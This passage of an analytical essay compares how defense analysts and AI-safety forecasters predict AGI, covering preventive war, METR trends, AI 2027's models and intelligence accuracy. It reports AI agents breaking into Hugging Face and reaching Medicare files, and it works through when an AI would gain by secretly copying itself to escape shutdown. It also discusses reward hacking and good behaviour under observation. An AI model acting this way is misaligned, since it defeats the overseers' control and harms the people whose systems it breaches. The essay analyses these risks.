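| The rival promises to share the benefits of AGI | 0.5 | 75 | 30 | 0.80 |
| The government uses cheap, deniable sabotage instead | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 0.20 |

The last row is probably the most worrying. Mueller points out that when an attack takes few resources, even a very small chance of success may make it tempting. Threats of retaliation also work poorly against sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it. But an attack small enough to hide may do only limited damage.

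Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thinks wars between great powers will remain rare because the damage they do is so obvious. He advises Washington not to oversell what AGI could do for the US military if the United States is ahead and its rival is nervous. This restraint keeps q low in the calculation. He concedes that the government's statements carry little weight compared with those of companies that want to attract investment.

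An AI-safety forecaster would object that the calculation covers only the rival's AI. Bombing Chinese data centers would not make an American AI system easier to control. If an uncontrolled AGI would harm everyone, including the country that built it, both governments have a reason for restraint that the formula leaves out.

### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Defense analysts also consider arms control when two states arm against each other. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why it works badly for AI. Software that guides delivery drones can, with modest changes, guide armed ones, so to distinguish the two uses, an inspector would need access to code and data that reveal commercial and military secrets. Nuclear power was an easier case because inspectors could visit a reactor without learning much about the rest of a country's forces.

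Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to deliberately make military AI recognizable. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems or run them on dedicated chips and isolated networks. As a precedent, they cite American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets, which were deployed in the same ways in the 1960s. By the 1970s, military planners had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground. Outsiders could then tell them apart, although that was not the purpose of the move.

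However, an AI system without a watermark is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The cartel would need audits to confirm that an unmarked system had no military use, and these would bring back at least some of the intrusion that made arms control unattractive.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their plan works only if members cannot keep a secret lead for long or gain a great deal from it, and if the first state to reach AGI does not gain an advantage large enough to eliminate its adversaries. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion would deny that these conditions hold. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 reaches a pace of a year's progress every week, at which the two-month American lead equals more than eight years of ordinary progress.

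The cartel would also fail to cover Agent-4, the system that causes the trouble in that story, because a rule about marking military AI would not apply to a company's internal research model. Restrictions on how companies use AI to build better AI would address the problem more directly, but analysts who start from the distinction between civilian and military technology have less reason to think of them.

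### Whether machines can exercise judgment

Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, is more skeptical than any contributor to the collection. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero.

Lindsay's argument about war uses a model familiar to military officers, which describes decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can observe, automated weapons can act, and AI can predict what the data do not show. But Lindsay thinks people must still supply the judgment that guides the loop, such as what a country values and what it is willing to kill and die for. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn." More automation would therefore make armies more dependent on human judgment. Lindsay also suspects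 a good deal of self-interested hype, but he worries mainly about ordinary failures, such as officers who expect too much of AI and governments that stumble into long wars because of it.

Lindsay is more convincing about war than about AGI. Countries fight for political ends, and more computing power cannot settle whether Taiwan is worth risking a nuclear exchange. But an AI system could lack any moral commitment and still do most cognitive work at or above human level. Lindsay avoids this difficulty by defining AGI strictly, as a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas. Even under that definition, a near-zero probability for 2041 requires almost complete confidence in a philosophical argument that many informed people reject. Most practitioners in IST's survey expected AGI by 2035.

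The AI results of 2026 count against part of Lindsay's argument. He accepts that machines outperform people at many specific tasks, and gives chess and Go as examples. The three-hour software tasks in METR's result for Anthropic's Mythos model are very different from board games. But they still provide little evidence about judgment in Lindsay's sense, because people chose the tasks and decided what counted as success.

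The break-in at Hugging Face is more awkward for him, because people can find it alarming without believing that OpenAI's agents cared about anything. Showing that a machine lacks judgment is not very reassuring if it can do damage without it. Similarly, if battlefield operations move too fast for commanders to follow, as IST's practitioners feared, commanders will not have time to make the decisions they still have the right to make.

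### Invention and adoption

Another group of analysts accepts that AI will change the balance of power but expects the advantage to go to the country that uses it best, whoever invents it. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay that Vandenbroeck reposted online, makes this case. AI researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so a race to reach it has no clear finish line. Earlier technologies took a long time to matter. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1799 and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes got power outlets only many years later. The German engineer Nicolaus Otto built the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the American company Ford came to dominate the early car market because it was better at production.

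The essay therefore recommends that Washington train officials to use AI, modernize its data systems and spend billions of dollars on procurement, especially for the Pentagon. China already aims for widespread AI adoption across industries by 2027. Other security writers argue similarly. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the competition as a "diffusion marathon," and the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deployment. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races with China, and the race to innovate is only one of them.

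The historical examples support this view partly because of which ones the essay uses. The atomic bomb fits it badly. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States used the bomb in August 1945, without first having to spread the technology through its economy. (The American monopoly then lasted only four years, which is some comfort to those who doubt that a lead in AGI would be permanent.)

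Much therefore depends on whether AGI would be more like electricity or the bomb. AGI might differ from both, because it could help with its own adoption. A machine that did most cognitive work could redesign a factory or write the software that connects a new system to an old one, which electricity could not do. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion expect something like this. The essay instead relies on the weaknesses of models from September 2025, including shallow reasoning and hallucinations. METR's result suggests that at least some of these have become less of an obstacle.

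The argument from adoption is also about national power and barely covers loss of control. If AI systems are hard to control, a country that quickly builds them into its power grid and army will become more exposed to them, even as it pulls ahead of its rivals.

### How the same training leads to different forecasts

Analysts who accept realism can still disagree about whether to race for AGI. John Mearsheimer, an offensive realist, argues that a state is safest when it is much stronger than its rivals, so his followers could conclude that the United States must get AGI first. Kenneth Waltz, a defensive realist, argues that other states tend to combine against one that reaches for dominance. His followers could agree with Mearsheimer about anarchy and competition and still conclude that racing would provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent.

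Security writers are divided about racing to build AGI. An article in War on the Rocks describes "sprinters" who expect the first country with AGI to gain a lasting and probably permanent advantage. The sprinters it names are technologists, such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, but RAND's paper on diffusion attributes much the same belief to national security circles. Other critics, writing in Lawfare, accept that American superiority in AI is useful at the margin but deny that it justifies skipping the usual cost-benefit analysis.

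Many defense analysts also rely on ideas that have little to do with realism. Vaynman and Volpe put much of their hope in companies and shared rules, Mueller studies what leaders believe, and Lindsay thinks about how organizations work. Their shared education in international relations evidently doesn't determine when they expect AGI, either. Vaynman and Volpe assume it could arrive in the early to mid-2030s, Kreps puts it between about 2040 and 2055, and Lindsay does not expect it at all.

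Analysts' training better explains what they leave out, but there are exceptions here too. In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, published a commentary that called AGI an arbitrary term and argued that policymakers should concentrate on deployment and adoption. Four months later, CNAS carried The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which says that nobody knows whether humans could control AGI or survive it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, says that strategists and military experts could until recently laugh at AI futurists, and it treats superintelligence as a serious security threat. RAND has run crisis games about rogue AI. So the standard tools make it easy to overlook an AI system with aims of its own, but analysts can still add one to the list of adversaries once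 they have some reason to look for it.

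## What training in machine learning and decision theory leads forecasters to expect

AI-safety forecasters usually start with the AI system itself, which is easy to overlook when using the standard tools of international relations. Many have learned from machine learning to extend measured trends, to ask whether AI will speed up AI research, and to think about what a trained system will try to do. They take from decision theory the rule that a very large loss deserves attention even if it is improbable. These habits explain much of what *AI 2027* contains and help explain why governments play such a small part in the forecasts behind it.

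### Extending a measured trend

People who train neural networks have often seen trends continue despite experts' objections. In the collection that Mitre and colleagues edited, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", which is that systems that learn from a great deal of data and computing power keep overtaking systems into which researchers have built their own ideas. If that continues, growth in computing power is a better guide to what AI will be able to do than a list of things machines cannot do.

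The trend that forecasters use most is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the chance of success is

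p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls. The headline figure is h.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a time horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A working month of 167 hours is about 31 times as long, so the horizon has to double about five times to reach it. The predicted date depends on which part of the past trend a forecaster extrapolates.

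| Period used for the trend | Days per doubling | Horizon reaches one working month |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 | July 2028 |
| 2023 onward | 131 | September 2027 |
| 2024 onward | 89 | February 2027 |

Forecasters who think something changed in 2024 will use the last row, while those who suspect a lucky run will use the first. The data don't yet show who is right, and the choice moves the date by 17 months.

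The starting point is also uncertain, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. On the fastest trend, that range would put the date anywhere from October 2026 to April 2027. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. If the full 20 percent applied to Opus 4.5, the date would be about one month later on the fastest trend and two months later on the slowest. The correction also flattens the recent trend somewhat, because it changed older models' results less.

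The choice of tasks matters more than these statistical details. METR measured a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, but only 7 hours and 11 minutes after leaving out the tasks published online. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the model simply did very well on a handful of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks covered one to four hours, the range where the best models of 2025 were.

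METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A working month is ten times that, so even if a model reached a one-month horizon in February 2027, METR's current tests could not confirm it.

Such a model could not replace an employee for a month either, because it would fail half the time, and higher reliability is much harder to reach. Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on 12-hour tasks, but it succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about an hour. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by a main contributor to the original research, says that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

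Still, people who extend these trends sometimes underestimate progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member describes software forecasts that felt "much too conservative" a month after making them. The long-run trend had implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* responds to the criticism of relying too heavily on straight lines by arguing that a straight line is a great place to start a forecast.

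Forecasters who extend a straight line also assume that the conditions that produced it will continue. From 2019 to 2025, investors kept paying for larger training runs, Taiwan kept exporting chips, and no government stopped a leading company from building its next model. A defense analyst would want to know how long each of these conditions will last. Nobody could foresee a blockade of Taiwan from METR's graph, and the damage would appear there only when new models failed to arrive.

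### Feedback from AI to AI research

Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion think progress will outpace a straight-line trend. They express AI's contribution to AI research as a multiplier. If AI help doubles the speed of research, a year's progress takes six months, and the resulting systems may raise the multiplier again. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which updates the models behind *AI 2027*, divides the process into automating coding, automating research taste (the judgment of which experiments are worth running), and the intelligence explosion.

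AI speeds up research as a whole much less than it speeds up coding, because experiments still have to wait for computing power. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) guess that if AI made many researchers 50 percent more productive, algorithmic progress might speed up by only 15 percent.

Even the effect on coding is hard to measure. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites two conflicting results. In a randomized trial by METR, open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. When Anthropic later surveyed its own technical staff, the median answer was that AI had doubled their coding speed. The tools had improved in between, but the trial timed people at work while the survey collected impressions, so the difference between the results is not a reliable measure of progress.

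Forecasters who think this way focus on a few companies and the models they use internally. Their view differs sharply from the argument that national power depends on adoption. If the decisive gains come from AI research, one company with enough chips can produce them without any ministry or factory changing how it works.

Brundage concedes that bureaucracy may delay military use of AI through slow procurement, aversion to risk and a strong preference for human control, but he expects competition to make delay intolerable. He asserts this more than he argues for it. People who have spent years inside a defense ministry might point out that ministries have tolerated very damaging delays before.

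### How *AI 2027* gets its dates

The scenario's timetable depends on a forecast of when a leading company will have a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic define this as an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5 percent of its computing budget. They estimate the date in two ways.

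Their simpler method extends METR's trend. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes, the length of task that the best public model of March 2025 completed 80 percent of the time, and assumes a first doubling in 4.5 months. Jurkovic thinks a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 1.5 working months. Lifland puts the requirement at ten years on METR's tasks because real work is much messier. They also give a 40 to 45 percent probability that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Their central estimates produce the following dates, before any adjustment for cost, unreleased models or help from AI.

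| Horizon required | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 working years (Lifland) | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Lifland and Jurkovic ran many simulations with varying inputs and included a speedup from AI research assistance, which makes the forecast dates considerably earlier. Both of their medians were 2027.

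The other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and estimates when AI will match the best human experts on it. It then adds time for everything the tasks leave out, such as working in very large codebases, managing without ready-made tests and running several projects at once. At the pace of progress in 2024, Lifland's central estimates for these gaps add up to about three and a half years. Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch made their own estimates, which add up to just over six years. The resulting medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. They differ by up to five years, even though all three used the same model, because the model requires many judgments that no data can supply.

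Both methods assume no major war or pandemic, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious disruption to supplies. The forecasters account for geopolitics and the wider economy in a final adjustment, which moved Lifland's median from 2028 to 2030, Jurkovic's from 2027 to 2028 and FutureSearch's from 2032 to 2033. The subjects defense analysts study therefore add only one or two years, and the published forecast does not explain how that figure was reached. Forecasting what would happen without interference is reasonable, and Lifland and Jurkovic state this condition openly, but readers who remember only the date will miss it.

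A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objects most strongly to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less, the total time for any number of doublings is at most

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite by December 2028, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still produced a superhuman coder by 2035 in half its runs. titotal sees no evidence for this curve and argues that the forecast as a whole had very little empirical validation.

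Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several specific corrections and paid titotal $500 for them. On the main point, they replied that they would rather estimate an important factor by judgment than leave it out for lack of data. They thought acceleration was most plausible for very long tasks, since an AI that could do a 100-year project would probably need few new skills for a 1,000-year one. Lifland had already revised the models in May 2025, which moved his medians to 2029 and 2030. He later disclosed a programming error that had exaggerated the early help from AI and shifted the median by about nine months.

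titotal is right that no data single out the accelerating curve. But it matters less for the broad conclusion than for the year 2027. With ordinary exponential growth and Jurkovic's threshold, the table above still gives the end of 2028.

Other critics doubt the method of adding up gaps. *Comments on AI 2027* records the objection that researchers tend to find new gaps as soon as they close the old ones. A reply there concedes that some people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, but argues that RE-Bench is much closer to the real work than earlier tests. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch adds that forecasting inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

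Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timetable was close to Kokotajlo's own median when the team began writing. The models did not produce the timetable and are better treated as a check on whether it was reasonable. This weakens any claim that training in quantitative methods led the authors to 2027, since at least one of them expected something similar before the calculations existed.

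### How the scenario has held up

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared events with its predictions for 2025. For each quantity it divided actual progress by the scenario's predicted progress, and it concluded that progress overall was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. It averaged within categories first so that seven predictions about computing power would not dominate the result. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75 percent.

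| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which a wider group of forecasters made similar mistakes. They expected a score of 88 percent on the same software test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 percent, and they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Both groups overestimated progress on the test and underestimated the market, which is a problem for anyone who uses test scores to predict economic effects.

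At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the passage from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their timelines soon shortened again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers. The project's next update shortened the team's timelines slightly further.

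These revisions are a strength of the approach because readers can see how far off the authors were and in which direction. But almost everything the authors graded concerns technology and business. The scenario's political claims, such as how a president would respond to a rogue AI, are mostly about later years, and a pace multiplier will be little help in judging them.

### AI systems as agents with goals

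People trained in machine learning also learn to ask what a system has learned to do, which may differ from what its developers wanted because training rewards behavior that scores well. Brundage gives the example of AI systems that don't solve a coding problem but write what they expect a person to accept as a solution. He argues that it is increasingly easy to build systems that know what people want, and harder to make sure that they care about it.

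Forecasters extend Bengio's point about self-preservation into a more general argument, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. The argument also covers money, computing power and freedom from interference, so forecasters can expect a system with a long-term goal to seek all of these even if they don't know what the goal is. Brundage gives the example of a system meant to advance mathematics that hacks its way out of a computer network so that nobody can interrupt its work.

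For example, suppose an AI has an 80 percent chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and no chance if people shut it down, and there is a 25 percent chance that they will. Its overall chance of success is then 60 percent. If it copies itself to a server nobody knows about, that chance rises to 80 percent as long as it isn't detected, but people will shut it down if they catch it. An AI that cared only about its goal would gain from the attempt only if the chance of detection was below 25 percent.

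A system could behave perfectly under close observation and still try to escape when it expected nobody to notice. AI-safety forecasters are less reassured than most people by good behavior in tests, because a system may obey either because it is loyal or because it is well supervised.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "cared about nothing else". A system that also valued obeying its developers, or that only cared about finishing the current conversation, would have much less reason to escape. Much of the disagreement about misalignment is over how likely training is to produce an AI with a strong long-term goal, and the argument only shows what would follow if it did.

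Realists should recognize this reasoning from Mearsheimer's theory, in which states with very different ambitions all seek security because a conquered state can pursue none of them. Forecasters apply the same logic to machines. A realist who rejects their conclusion has to explain why an AI system is not the kind of thing that has ambitions, or why people would remain strong enough to restrain it. Fearon's remark that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories and thousands of human decisions offers some support for the second explanation. Forecasters tend to say little about those factories and decisions, or about the officials and allies who might refuse to cooperate.

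### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. People on both sides had already described something similar. Mitre's list of five problems included an AI that escapes its confinement, and Brundage had warned of systems that break out of networks.

A forecaster would first ask why the agents broke in. If breaking in helped them do well on their test, the incident supports the argument about instrumental goals, even if the agents had no interest in their own survival. If they misunderstood what the test allowed, clearer instructions might prevent another break-in. The forecaster would also wonder whether more capable agents would have left any trace.

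The ideas of Mueller and Kreps raise a different concern. If the agents had entered a Chinese government network, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe an American company's claim that nobody had ordered the attack, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan. Switching off the agents would not have helped them decide. A hotline between the two governments might have helped, but it would not have affected how the next model behaved.

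Brundage's chapter combines these concerns better than most. Besides loss of control, he fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to one another so quickly that serious damage occurs before any person can intervene. He takes the name from the 2010 stock market flash crash. Such a war could happen without misaligned AI or a government that wants to fight.

### Competition and cut corners

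Brundage mainly argues that competition leads AI companies to neglect safety. Testing takes time, the company that skips it gains customers, and much of the damage from an accident falls on other people. As evidence, he notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. He also says external tests now last a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months.

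Companies' greater experience could explain some of the hurry. But Brundage argues that if it did, they should be fixing more of the known or easily discovered problems before release. He cites the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. The few cases are suggestive evidence for his explanation, but they don't rule out simple mistakes.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Suppose that a company gains 10 from its rival by skipping a test, and that each skipped test adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which each company would lose 600. Each skipped test then gives each company an expected loss of 6. The table shows the result for one company.

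| | The rival tests | The rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests | 0 | −16 |
| The company skips the test | +4 | −12 |

The company does better in both columns if it skips the test. But if both companies skip it, each ends up with −12 when it could have had 0. If each would lose 2,000 in a disaster, the expected loss from skipping a test rises to 20, and testing becomes the better choice even for a company whose rival skips it. A company's beliefs about the size of the danger can therefore matter as much as the competition it faces.

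Brundage's remedy comes largely from arms control. He wants common safety standards, inspections that track advanced chips the way nuclear inspectors track material, and penalties that range from export controls to the threat of military action. His dates deserve more caution. In his 2025 chapter he expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of that year, but METR found that Opus 4.5 still failed about half the time on software tasks that take people five hours. He also predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

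### Expected value and RAND's part in it

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, so by this measure, halving that chance is worth as much as saving 40 million people for certain. Someone who thinks AI will probably turn out well can still conclude that preventing a catastrophe should come before almost everything else.

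The expected loss depends on a probability that no experiment can establish. If the true chance is 0.01 percent, the expected loss falls to 800,000 lives. None of the AI-safety leaders who answered the 2026 summit poll considered the probability tiny. Critics who accuse the community of letting tiny probabilities of enormous losses dominate its thinking are therefore mostly unfair to its leaders. People with these leaders' beliefs don't need an unusual decision theory to be alarmed.

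Defense planners have reasoned in much the same way since the early Cold War. They spend heavily to deter a nuclear war that most of them consider unlikely, and the case for preventive attack that worries Mueller also weighs a probability against a loss. RAND helped develop these methods. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, was a consultant there, and in 1950 the RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game later called the prisoner's dilemma. Daniel Ellsberg, a strategic analyst at RAND, showed in 1961 that people often avoid bets with unknown odds in ways that the standard theory of expected value cannot explain.

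Defense analysts still use game theory. In the same RAND collection as Brundage's chapter, Kreps describes the choice between openness and secrecy about AGI as a prisoner's dilemma between states. The corner-cutting companies in Brundage's chapter face much the same dilemma. The two communities apply the same mathematics to different players and different losses, so decision theory alone cannot explain why they expect different things from AGI.

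## Secret intelligence and inside knowledge of AI companies

People who use the same mathematics will still reach different forecasts if they start from different facts. Some defense analysts read classified assessments, which are government judgments based on secret sources and restricted to readers with security clearances. Some AI-safety forecasters have worked at AI companies or have friends there, so they hear about unreleased models, internal tests and plans. Each community could therefore suspect that the other would change its mind if it knew more. This is plausible for a few questions, such as how close a rival is to having a particular weapon. But the evidence that secrets make forecasts more accurate is weak, and the two communities disagree most about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

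### What each source can show

An intelligence agency can intercept messages, photograph buildings from orbit and recruit foreign officials. It may learn how many advanced chips a rival has bought, what the rival's military wants AI for, which companies the rival's spies have broken into and what its leaders tell one another in private. The leaders' private conversations may be the most valuable, because governments seldom disclose what they fear, and Mueller's calculation about preventive attack depends on what a government believes.

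Secret intelligence gives defense analysts information about people. An intercepted call between two Chinese officials could reveal that they distrust an American promise, but it would not help analysts work out what a neural network does when nobody is monitoring it. If analysts worry most about dangers for which they have evidence, secret intelligence, like their training, would lead them to focus on rival states.

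Inside knowledge and secret intelligence cover almost entirely different subjects. Staff at an AI company may know what the next model can do, which safety tests it failed, which lines of research the company has dropped and how often its agents do things nobody asked for. They usually know much less about how the Chinese government would react to an accident.

Secret intelligence can include inside knowledge of AI companies. A spy for the United States inside a Chinese AI company would pass on what the company knows, so an analyst in Washington with a security clearance may know more about Chinese models than any forecaster in California does. Forecasters usually know more than analysts about American companies' models. Mitre told senators in 2025 that one of the challenges with AI is that the government isn't developing it, and he urged them to make sure national security officials understand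 what is happening with the technology.

Outsiders get only part of either kind of information. People with a clearance can read secret assessments but cannot publish them, and everyone else has to wait for declassified documents and public summaries. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a December 2025 Pentagon report to Congress, which found that China's best models were catching up with American ones. Readers of such a report see its conclusion but not any secret evidence behind it. They hardly needed that evidence in this case, because Stanford's public AI Index put the gap at roughly 3 points in 2026, down from 17 in 2023.

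Inside knowledge reaches outsiders through former employees, such as Kokotajlo and Brundage, and through conversations with current ones. Companies also publish incident reports and system cards, which describe a new model and the tests it went through. But each company decides what to include. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that three incident reports from the summer of 2026 varied in detail and rigor, and they still want to know what instructions the AI systems had received. A forecaster would need those instructions to tell a misaligned system from a badly worded test.

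In an open letter from the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies said there was a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. The letter is good evidence that many people with inside knowledge are worried. It is harder to use in a forecast, because "a real risk" could mean 2 percent or 50 percent, and outsiders cannot tell whether the signatories had seen something alarming at work or were relying on published research.

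### The Medicare files

An AI company may know about a breach for days or weeks before it tells the affected government. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks later.

The dates also show that inside knowledge is limited, because companies can only share what they have noticed. OpenAI took at least a month to find out what its own agent had done, and during that time its staff had no advantage over officials in Canberra. A forecaster who expects future AI systems to hide their actions should expect this problem to get worse.

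In late August, an OpenAI employee who knew about the breach had good reason to think similar incidents were more likely, while an Australian official with the highest clearance may not have had that reason. By mid-September, both had the same basic facts. If such gaps in knowledge caused the disagreement between defense analysts and AI-safety forecasters, it should shrink whenever a company discloses an incident. IST's survey closed too early to test this.

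### Whether secret intelligence improves forecasts

The most detailed record of forecasts by cleared analysts comes from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied reports by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. Internal versions of the reports gave numerical probabilities, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. From 3,881 judgments, they kept 1,514 forecasts with a numerical probability and a clear outcome. Experts from outside the analysts' division judged what had happened.

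Mandel and Barnes scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the analyst gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074. They were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and their forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes. The best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock explained about 20 percent.

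The analysts were also too cautious, since events they called likely happened more often than they predicted and events they called unlikely happened less often. When Mandel and Barnes moved every forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent, the typical gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

This record is impressive, but it does not show that secret information made the analysts accurate, because nobody without that information answered the same questions. Tetlock's experts answered different questions and knew that researchers would analyze their answers anonymously. The Canadian analysts had to defend each judgment to a manager, and Mandel and Barnes suggest that this made them more careful. Another possible explanation is that the questions were easy. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up on 3,622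 forecasts, found no support for this, since the reports' most authoritative judgments were as accurate as the wider set.

The Canadian forecasts also covered no more than about a year. An analyst's skill at predicting whether a government will fall by December is little evidence that they can predict whether AGI will arrive by 2032.

A U.S. study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), is less favorable to intelligence reports. Stastny and Lehner took 99 questions from 41 reports that experts from several agencies had written together, and posted them on a prediction market that the U.S. intelligence community ran for its own staff. In a prediction market, participants buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. The reports used phrases like "moderate confidence"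 instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts shared the work of reading them and estimating the probabilities they implied.

On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points away from the outcome, and the reports' were 42 points away. Market participants had seen more recent news, but this probably explains little of the difference, because the market's advantage was largest when the question came only a few weeks after the report and almost disappeared when the delay was longer than 50 days.

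The readers also disagreed about what the reports meant. Two or more people read the report for 83 of the questions, and their estimates differed by 50 points or more on 22 of them. Officials could likewise disagree about a classified assessment of China's AI program, with one concluding that a breakthrough was unlikely and another that it was probable.

Stastny and Lehner's comparison cannot show whether secret information helps forecasters, because the people on both sides had access to it. The reports' readers provide a rough test, since they made their own forecasts before and after reading each report. Their forecasts became more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that could be due to chance. So restricted reports by leading government experts made little difference to how well other experienced analysts could forecast. But in 37 cases readers moved away from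 a report's conclusion after reading it, and 32 of those changes were improvements, so the evidence in a report may sometimes be better than its forecast.

Mandel objected in a 2019 reply that the readers had not kept their own opinions out of their estimates. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, describes his evidence. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98. This figure is imprecise because there were only five readers, but it suggests that the study measured the readers at least as much as the reports. Mandel also found that the readers' own forecasts had about the same Brier scores as the market, which casts doubt on the benefit of the crowd. Lehner and Stastny published a response to Mandel in 2019.

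### The claim that outsiders beat cleared analysts

In November 2013, David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the top forecasters in a government-funded tournament had done about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts. Many people have since cited this as proof that good judgment beats secret information.

The data support a more modest claim. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company behind the winning forecasters, report that its best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the intelligence community's classified market. This main comparison covered 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Fewer than a fifth had closed when Ignatius wrote, so his figure probably came from somewhere else. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler also concede that nobody compared superforecasters alone with the analysts.

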